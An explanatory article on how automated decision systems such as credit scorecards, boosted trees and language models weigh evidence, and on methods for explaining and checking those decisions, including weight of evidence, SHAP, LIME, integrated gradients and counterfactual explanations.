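# Explaining how an automated decision system weighed evidence, and checking the explanation

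## What it means for a system to weigh evidence, and for an explanation to be faithful

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a case and returns a decision, score or recommendation. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to rank job applicants, and hospitals use them for advice on treatment. An explanation of a decision is an account of which information affected it, and by how much. Statisticians, computer scientists and lawyers have developed several ways to produce these explanations. Checking whether an explanation is true is harder, because false explanations can be just as plausible.

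Credit is a convenient example. In most jurisdictions, a refused applicant has a legal right to know why, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of machine-written explanations for credit models. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 81% of the financial firms it surveyed were adopting AI in some form, and that 54% had at least piloted it for credit risk modelling. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous, so an explanation must often account for a recommendation that a person then acted on.

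### Three kinds of system

A points score is a short table that lists the fixed number of points each factor adds or subtracts. A factor is one piece of information about the case, such as income or a missed payment. A total above some cutoff means approval, so anyone with the table can redo the decision by hand.

A trained statistical model learns its rule from records of past cases. Lenders usually use gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small branching rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, whose outputs the software adds together. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that these models outperform simpler, readable ones by enough that lenders are unwilling to give up the advantage. No single line in the model corresponds to "a missed payment", and the effect of a missed payment on the score depends on which branches the rest of the application follows.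 In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, gradient boosting made up 32% of all AI uses, compared with 10% for transformers, the design behind today's language models. The balance has probably shifted since then. By April 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance was reporting that 71% of firms used generative AI and 75% used older machine learning, though these figures count firms rather than uses, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

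A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a loan application and a question, it writes an answer, and it also writes reasons if the user asks for them. Any account a language model gives of its own decision is a self-explanation. Developers train many recent models, known as reasoning models, to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users seldom see the chain of thought itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary of it.

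The kinds can also be combined. Researchers have proposed having a tree model make the decision and giving the numbers that describe it to a separate language model, which writes a paragraph explaining the decision to the loan officer.

### Weight of evidence

To say that any of these systems "weighs" evidence is a figure of speech, but the figure has an exact version. The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German naval ciphers during the Second World War, and there they needed a way to add up many small clues. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey he gave at a 1983 conference, defined the weight that evidence E lends to a hypothesis H as

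$$W(H:E)=\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. The formula is used with odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and Good stated the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

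Suppose a lender has seen four loans repaid for every one that went bad. Before anyone reads the application, the odds of repayment (the prior odds) are 4 to 1. The applicant has a steady job, which is twice as common among people who repay as among people who default, so the odds double to 8 to 1. The applicant has also missed a payment, which is four times as common among people who default, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. That is about a 67% chance of repayment, below the 75% the lender requires.

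| | Odds of repayment | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| After the steady job (×2) | 8 to 1 | 89% | 2.08 |
| After the missed payment (÷4) | 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Lender's cutoff | 3 to 1 | 75% | 1.10 |

The final odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, and the lender refuses the loan. In log-odds, using natural logarithms, the same calculation is the sum 1.39 + 0.69 − 1.39 = 0.69. The missed payment exactly cancels the prior only by coincidence.

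Logarithms are useful here because a fact's weight should not depend on the order in which the facts are considered. In the table, where the job came first, it raised the probability by 9 percentage points. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the odds from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%, and the job then raises the probability to 67%, a gain of 17 points. On the log-odds scale, the job adds 0.69 in either order.

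The simple sum holds only under a condition. Good's general rule, which he restated in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (2003), is

$$W(H:E_1\,\&\,E_2)=W(H:E_1)+W(H:E_2\mid E_1)$$

where the last term is the weight of the second fact for someone who already knows the first. It equals the second fact's ordinary weight if the two facts are independent given the outcome: among people who repay, knowing that someone has a steady job must reveal nothing about missed payments, and the same must hold among people who default. Real applications will often break this condition, since people in steady work presumably miss fewer payments. The extreme case is double counting. If the same missed payment reaches the lender twice, once from its own files and once from a credit bureau, the naive sum subtracts 1.39 twice and arrives at odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The correct weight of the second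 report is zero. Good made the point about juries: a juror who holds it against the accused that he is in the dock uses the same evidence twice, because the trial will go over the reasons that put him there.

The cutoff and the prior in the table are not evidence about this applicant. The 75% cutoff reflects what a default costs the lender and what a good loan earns. Good insisted that weights of evidence depend on probabilities alone, and that the stakes enter afterwards, when someone has to act. The prior describes the lender's past customers. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues adapted Good's measure to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They count it as an advantage that the measure keeps the prior separate from the evidence. People notoriously neglect base rates, and many explanation methods never display them.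 *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses the measure as a yardstick for other methods' scores.

All this concerns how much a fact ought to count, given how often it accompanies each outcome. The weight of a factor in a particular system is a separate quantity, namely how strongly a change in that factor moves that system's decision. A badly built system might divide the odds by ten for a missed payment when the records support four. An explanation that reported "divided by ten" would then describe a bad decision correctly. (Engineers also use "weights" for the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network. Those are better called parameters, as no one of them need correspond to any factor.)

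### Three questions an explanation may answer

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examined what American law requires when people have to explain their decisions. They concluded that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a given input influenced the output. They wanted it to list the main factors, ideally in order of significance, or to establish whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. They also asked why two similar cases came out differently, which takes at least two decisions to answer. Listing factors and measuring their influence are separate claims, so there are three questions to keep apart: which factors counted, how much each one counted, and what change would have altered the decision.

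Only the job and the missed payment counted in the loan decision. Ruling out other factors matters as much as listing these two, since people often ask for an explanation to confirm that race or some other forbidden factor wasn't used.

A factor's contribution to a decision is always relative to some comparison case. An explanation that gives contributions of +0.69 and −1.39 without the comparison leaves those numbers without a definite meaning. Here, the −1.39 compares the missed payment with knowing nothing about the applicant's payment history. Suppose that 10% of people who repay have missed a payment, and 40% of people who default. A missed payment then divides the odds of repayment by four, which is a change of −1.39 in log-odds. But 90% of people who repay have a clean record, against 60% of people who default, so a clean record multiplies the odds by 1.5. Compared with a clean record,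 the missed payment therefore divides the odds by six, a change of −1.79 in log-odds. Both −1.39 and −1.79 are correct, but for different comparison cases.

A counterfactual case is a copy of the application with something changed, used to find what would have altered the decision. Without the missed payment, the odds are 8 to 1, above the cutoff, so the lender grants the loan. Without the job, the lender still refuses, even though the job counted in the original assessment. A factor can also stop being decisive while its weight stays the same. If the lender required 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the missed payment would weigh as much as it does now, but leaving it out would no longer be enough to get the loan. Replacing it with a clean record would be enough, because the odds would then be 12 to 1.

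### Faithful and plausible

Any of these answers can sound right and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's decision. They thought it was dangerous to confuse the two, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

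Suppose the lender's system ignores payment history and subtracts its 1.39 for the applicant's postcode. Nearly every reader would be satisfied with "refused because of a missed payment", although it would be false, and many would find the true explanation, "refused because of the postcode", outrageous. An applicant who acted on the false explanation would be no nearer to a loan after a year of paying bills on time.

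A reader's agreement does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Readers can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how such a decision should be made. Their judgments therefore differ, even though whether the explanation matches the model does not depend on who reads it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

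Explanations can help people make better decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that supposedly highlights the words that drove its output. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system worked.

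Palod and colleagues showed people science and mathematics exam problems that were too hard for them to solve, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3% of the time, while those who also saw an argument for it accepted it 66.0% of the time. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and much of the extra acceptance went to correct answers. Still, an explanation can evidently make people more likely to accept an answer without having any connection to the process it seems to describe.

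Language models make the problem worse because they are good at producing plausible text. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) had language models rank the factors behind credit models' predictions, and warns that a language model working without the credit model's own figures may pick factors that sound right for credit in general but don't reflect the model being explained. A language model isn't obviously better at explaining its own decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer.

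*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and different proxies can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the proxies in use rest on three assumptions: that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it makes similar decisions on them, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The third assumption resembles the condition on the loan sum, but it concerns the model's arithmetic rather than the facts about borrowers. A points score satisfies it by construction, while boosted trees generally don't.

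Herrewijnen and colleagues think all three assumptions fail for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the output. A model may also give a film review the same rating after every word that expressed an opinion is deleted. These are good reasons to repeat tests and vary the wording, but not to give up on testing. The film review result is still informative, because it counts against any explanation that credited the deleted words. Jacovi and Goldberg had already given up on perfect faithfulness because they saw explanations as approximations that lose information. They wanted to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers could judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of cases.

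### Black-box and white-box access

The proxies a person can use depend on what access the operator gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. Black-box access means being able only to submit cases and see the outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect the parameters, the intermediate values that the network computes for a given case, and how the output responds to small changes in either. It also includes being able to train the model further. Some forms of access fall between the two, and access to records about the system, such as its training data and documentation, is a separate kind.

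Black-box access can reveal a fair amount about the loan decision. If the lender's system returns its probability, an investigator can submit the application with and without the missed payment, get 67% and 89%, convert both to log-odds, and recover the 1.39. If the system returns only "approve" or "refuse", the same pair of cases shows that the missed payment was decisive, but not how much weight it had. This method becomes harder to use as the number of factors grows. Twenty yes-or-no factors make just over a million possible applications, and if the model's factors interact, a weight measured on one application may not hold for another.

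*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to test, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the flaw. Each output does show how the system behaves on that input, provided that the auditor and the public are using the same system. Any inference from it to other inputs is a guess, and the quality of that guess depends on how the auditor chose the test cases.

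How much white-box access helps explain a decision depends on the system. For a points score, it shows exactly how the evidence was weighed, because the points table is the decision rule. For a language model, it provides billions of parameters, and someone still has to work out which of them, if any, relate to a missed payment.

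## Scores whose weights can be read directly

A points table needs no second document to explain it, but it does need careful reading. Lenders have long built such tables from logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up the evidence in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here *p* is the probability of default, $x_j$ is the applicant's value on factor *j*, $\beta_j$ is that factor's weight, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, applied this formula to 39,239 loans from the lender LendingClub, each with 24 factors. They took $\beta_j x_j$ as the contribution of factor *j*. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the prediction.

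A scorecard is a shorter version of the same sum, with whole-number weights. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) reproduces a five-row scorecard that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Two or more prior arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and an age of 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50.0% risk, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%. Those percentages are one unit of log-odds apart, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, whichever row it comes from. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is a quick way to make such a table, but Rudin warns that it tends to reduce accuracy. The algorithm that produced her example searches for the best whole numbers directly.

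### Reasons for refusal

A lender owes a refused applicant reasons for the decision, and with a scorecard it can list the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. But the number of points lost depends on the comparison case, which the scorecard doesn't specify.

Take a score with two factors, and an applicant whom the lender has refused.

| | Factor A | Factor B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
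| Maximum | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Average applicant | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| This applicant | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Shortfall from the maximum | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Shortfall from the average | 5 | 23 | 28 |

A is the main reason for refusal when the shortfall is measured from the maximum score (35 points to B's 25), but B is the main reason when it is measured from the average (23 points to A's 5). Both rankings are arithmetically correct. The first accounts for the gap between 40 and the maximum of 100, and the second for the gap between 40 and the average of 68.

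The average seems the better choice here, because measuring from the maximum gives nearly everyone the same reason. Even an average applicant loses 30 points on A and only 2 on B. But the lender still has to decide whose average to use. If approved applicants average 50 on A and 39 on B, the shortfalls become 25 and 24, and A is narrowly the main reason again. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs another calculation. With a cutoff of 60, raising B to the overall average would be enough (63 points), but raising A to it would not (45). If a letter lists "A, then B" without naming the comparison case, the applicant can't tell which calculation produced that order.

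The same choice is present in the logistic formula. For any comparison case with values $r_j$,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\Big(\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j r_j\Big)+\sum_j\beta_j(x_j-r_j)$$

The bracket is the comparison case's log-odds, and each remaining term is a contribution relative to that case. The contributions that Geng and colleagues use correspond to setting every $r_j$ to zero, which is an odd comparison for some factors. For instance, they code a loan's credit grade as a whole number. Numbering the grades from 1 instead of 0 would shift every applicant's contribution from credit grade by $\beta_j$ and the constant by $-\beta_j$, without changing any prediction.

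### Curves in place of single weights

A logistic regression with one weight for age has to treat the step from 30 to 40 like the step from 70 to 80. A generalized additive model gives each factor a curve instead:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The last sum is optional. Each of its terms covers one pair of factors and can be read as a heat map. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, built from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. It has 46 terms for single factors and ten for pairs. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The researchers shifted every curve to average zero over the patients, so being 86 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.4 relative to the average.

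They also built a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 factors and data from 195,901 patients. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not.

| | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single factors | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
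| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat the opaque models on both tasks. But the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, which is too many curves for a person to read. Caruana and colleagues instead ranked the terms by their contribution for each patient, and report that often fewer than 100 were relevant.

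### Overlapping factors

One of those rankings shows the difficulty of interpreting factors that overlap. The model gave a patient a 93% chance of readmission, and the four largest contributions came from the patient's 40 inpatient visits ever (0.31), 19 in the last twelve months (0.30), 10 in the last six (0.28) and 4 in the last three (0.21). Every visit in the last three months is also in the other three counts, so the four factors tend to rise and fall together.

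When factors are strongly correlated, the data can determine their combined contribution but not how it is split between them. Suppose a lender's form records income twice. Weights of 0.7 and 0, 0.35 and 0.35, or 2 and −1.3 all give the same prediction for every applicant, because only their sum matters. Real factors are seldom exact copies, so the data do favour one split, but the only evidence for it comes from the few cases where the factors differ. Refitting the score on a new sample of borrowers can therefore change the weights a lot, or even reverse a sign, while hardly changing the predictions.

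The four visit counts might well change rank if the hospital retrained the model on another year's patients, although Caruana and colleagues don't report trying this. Their combined contribution of about 1.1, which triples the odds, would probably change less than any single count's. In lending, the same person can therefore be refused under two equally accurate scorecards for different main reasons, each faithful to its own scorecard. Adding up related contributions before ranking them partly solves this problem. Geng and colleagues do this with home ownership, which their software splits into four yes-or-no columns.

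### The asthma weight

A factor can also overlap with something missing from the data. In the pneumonia model, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to decide whom to admit, and a hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

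Researchers first found the asthma pattern in the mid-1990s, in a set of readable rules. The same project had neural networks that predicted better, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but the team decided not to use them on patients. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. The later additive model suggests they were right to worry, because it also lowered the risk for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the 1990s team missed the chest pain pattern because the rule-based system learned no rule about it.

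An expert can correct the asthma term with one edit, by setting it to zero or redrawing it as positive, but this leaves any part of the effect that the model has put on an overlapping factor such as wheezing. Whether the original weight is an error depends on what the model is used for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict outcomes under usual care, but says it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

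Doctors could spot the asthma weight because it looked absurd. A wrong weight that looked reasonable would probably have passed the same inspection.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the opaque one. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nothing shows which cases those are. This is a good argument against imitations, but it doesn't cover every explanation. For example, the statement "the model does not take the postcode as an input" can be true of a model that nobody could write out in full.

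Imitating a score with a second model is riskier when factors overlap, because the second model can match the score's predictions while using different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race had weight in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history both correlate with race, so the linear model may have attributed to race an effect that COMPAS gets from age and criminal history. She claims only that COMPAS might not use race.

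Rudin thinks opaque models often predict no better than interpretable ones on structured data (tables whose columns are already meaningful), although better prediction is the usual argument for using them. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. From Florida data, an algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that use only age, sex and prior offences, and their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County. COMPAS's longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

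The evidence on accuracy is less one-sided than this example suggests. On the readmission data, logistic regression trails boosted trees by 0.03 in AUC, and the additive model closes the gap but uses over 4,000 terms. Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that a person can handle at once, so much of the disagreement is about how short a model must be to count as readable. Finding short, accurate models is also computationally hard. The search has to minimise the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each extra rule, where $\lambda=0.01$ means giving up to one percentage point of accuracy on the training data to save a rule. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would at least produce evidence case by case.

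### Free text

Rudin's claim is strongest where the data has meaningful columns, and a loan applicant's letter has none. A lender could give points to each word, but then "missed" would count the same in "missed two payments" and "never missed a payment". Text can still be used. Rudin's own work on New York's electricity grid drew on free-text trouble tickets, and the hospital data included summaries of doctors' notes. But a person or a program must first turn the text into factors for the points table. If a language model does that, the table shows exactly how "two missed payments" affected the score, but not how the model got "two missed payments" from the letter. Rudin has not yet met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, though she allows that there may be some. Tasks that require writing text are a clearer exception, because scorecards can't produce text.

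### A language model with an additive last step

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs reported an attempt to build readable sums into a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. A language model gives every candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, a score known as a logit. Steerling-8B computes the logit of candidate *y* as

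$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i^{\top}W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j^{\top}W_y+\varepsilon^{\top}W_y$$

The first sum covers labelled concepts, from a library of over 33,000 topics, tones and other categories. The number $k_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how active concept *i* is at that point in the text, and $K_i^{\top}W_y$ measures how strongly the concept favours candidate *y*. The second sum does the same for concepts that formed during training and have no labels. The last term is whatever the concepts do not capture. The final version uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for any one word.

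This split is guaranteed to be exact. If the model must answer "approve" or "refuse" in one word, the difference between the two logits is the log-odds of one answer against the other, so each concept contributes to those log-odds as a factor does in a logistic regression. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. An ordinary, opaque network still computes how active each concept is. A reader could see that "financial hardship" pushed towards refusal, but not why the network found financial hardship in the application.

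It is hard to say how much this readability reduces performance. Before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of readability, because Steerling-8B also had less training and an unusual design that fills in masked words in blocks. Madsen and colleagues also trained much smaller models with and without the concepts, and concluded that the loss in performance is small and doesn't grow with scale. Removing the leftover term would force every prediction through the concepts, but the developers kept it because removing it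 reduced the model's capability too much.

Concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the logit terms before instruction tuning. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the share from labelled concepts is smaller. The labels may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its label would be misleading even though its contribution would be numerically correct. In a hiring system, such a label could hide the factor an auditor was looking for. In a pilot study, people rated how well labels fitted the words typical of each concept. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. This is decent evidence that the library's labels suit those words, but it can't rule out hidden information in the concepts the model uses.

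Steerling-8B also retrieves training passages that resemble its output, but the developers don't claim that those passages caused it. Correcting the model through its concepts also works less cleanly than deleting an asthma term. When the developers steered it towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, another language model scored the results 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 out of 2 for writing quality. All of these measurements come from the company that built the model.

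## Dividing an opaque model's decision among its inputs

Because Guide Labs built Steerling-8B around a sum, it could split the model's output exactly. Most opaque models contain no such sum, so the usual approach is to run the unchanged model on altered copies of a case and work out from the results how much of the decision to credit to each factor. A procedure that does this is called an attribution method. The best known is SHAP, which is based on an idea from game theory.

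### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. For a model, the factors are the players and the output is the winnings. A coalition is a set of factors that count as present while all the others count as absent. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the factors in coalition $S$ are present, and $F$ is the set of all factors, the contribution of factor $i$ is

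$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when factor $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the formula gives the average change in output when $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the factors could be added one at a time.

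A hypothetical model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). The applicant in this example has both. High income counts as "absent" if the applicant's income is low, and the guarantor counts as "absent" if the applicant has none.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor first | 0 | 1 |
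| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each factor gets 0.5, and together they account for the whole difference between refusal and approval. But removing only one would not change the decision, because the other is enough for approval. A loan officer could therefore correctly tell the applicant both that the guarantor counted for half and that the loan would have been approved without the guarantor.

Suppose instead that the model required both a high income *and* a guarantor. The factor added second contributes 1, so each factor's average contribution is again 0.5.

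| | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Without the guarantor | Approved | Refused |
| Without either | Refused | Refused |

The contributions do not show which rule the lender uses, although an applicant whose guarantor is about to withdraw would want to know.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and gave an argument for dividing the credit this way. Only the Shapley formula satisfies the argument's three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, missing factors get nothing, and a factor's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the factor adds at least as much as before in every coalition. The proof takes $v$ as given, so someone still has to choose it.

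### What to put in place of an absent factor

Most models can't accept a blank, so the software has to replace an "absent" factor with some value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common choices. The software can insert a fixed value, as in the table above. It can also draw values at random from other applicants (the interventional version), or only from applicants who have the same values for the factors that are present (the conditional version).

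The choice affects the numbers even in the simple case. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and a fifth have guarantors, independently. The model then approves 60% of them. Income and guarantor each contribute 0.2 when measured from that average, instead of 0.5, because the gap to explain is smaller.

When factors are correlated, the interventional and conditional versions can differ on whether a factor counted at all. For example, a model might output 1 for applicants with high incomes and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have high incomes, but 80% do in the postcode of one high-income applicant. In the conditional version, learning only this applicant's postcode raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8, and the Shapley average gives the postcode 0.15 and income 0.35. The interventional version gives the postcode zero and income 0.5. An auditor who wants to know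 whether the model *uses* the postcode needs the interventional version. However, that version can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 19 and 30 years in the same job, so it can rely on the model's outputs for kinds of people who were not in its training data.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then simplify the calculation by assuming that the factors are independent, which gives the interventional version. The term "SHAP value" is therefore incomplete unless the lender also states which version it computed and which population it used. For a linear model with independent factors, the formula reduces to $\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the same contribution as in a logistic score with the average applicant as the comparison case.

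There is also the cost. With 24 factors there are 16.8 million coalitions, so practical software takes a sample of them.

This leaves a lender some room to choose. The 2023 blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* relays the argument that a company has little reason to reveal why it refused a loan, since applicants could then change just enough to get a different answer.

### A straight line near one case

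LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes a different route. The software makes many copies of the case with some factors switched off, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula $g$ to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[f(z)-g(z)\big]^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, $\pi(z)$ is the closeness weight of copy $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for long formulas. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. $g$ is an imitation of the kind Rudin objects to, although it only has to be accurate near one case.

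The user chooses the size of the neighbourhood. The "or" example has only four copies. Ignoring the penalty, each factor's coefficient is 0.5 if all four count equally, 0.33 if the weight halves for every factor removed, and 0.09 if it drops to a tenth. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficient falls from the Shapley value towards zero, which is the effect of removing one factor. The fitted line can also miss the case it is meant to explain. In the halving version, $g$ predicts 1.11 for the applicant, whose actual output is 1. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME's weights as heuristic for this reason. They worked out the weights for which the same regression yields Shapley values exactly, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

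### Adding up gradients

For neural networks, using the gradient takes less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a factor changes, and it can be calculated directly from the network's equations. An abrupt yes-or-no rule has no useful gradient, so let income $a$ and guarantee $b$ each range from 0 to 1, and let the output be $a+b-ab$, which matches the "or" rule when each input is 0 or 1. For the applicant with $a=b=1$, the gradient for income is $1-b=0$. Changing income slightly has no effect because the guarantee already suffices.

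Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a comparison case $r$ to the actual case $x$:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(r+t(x-r)\big)\,dt$$

Along the path from no income and no guarantee, the gradient at point $t$ is $1-t$, which averages 0.5. Each factor therefore gets 0.5 again, and the contributions still add up to the output. The method isn't much use for boosted trees, because their output changes in steps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

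### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave up on dividing credit. They proposed telling a refused applicant about a small change that would have led to approval. To find one, the software searches for a counterfactual case $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

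where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance from the real case. In practice the software raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each factor's change by how much that factor typically varies in the population, so that £1,000 of income and one year of age become comparable.

Under the "or" rule, an applicant with neither factor could have been approved with either a higher income or a guarantor. Which one the letter mentions depends on the distance measure, and an applicant who reads "you would have been approved with a guarantor" won't learn that a raise would also have worked. But the statement is easy to check. Anyone who can submit cases to the model can submit the applicant's case with a guarantor added and see whether it is approved. No list of contributions can be checked as directly. The check can't establish whether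 the lender will still be using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

### Testing an attribution

To test an attribution by deletion, a researcher replaces the factors with neutral values one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and plots how fast the output falls. The insertion test starts from a blank case and restores the factors in the same order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that SHAP's order succeeded in both tests against a random order, though a random order is easy to beat. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and the result held for all five random draws of the comparison data.

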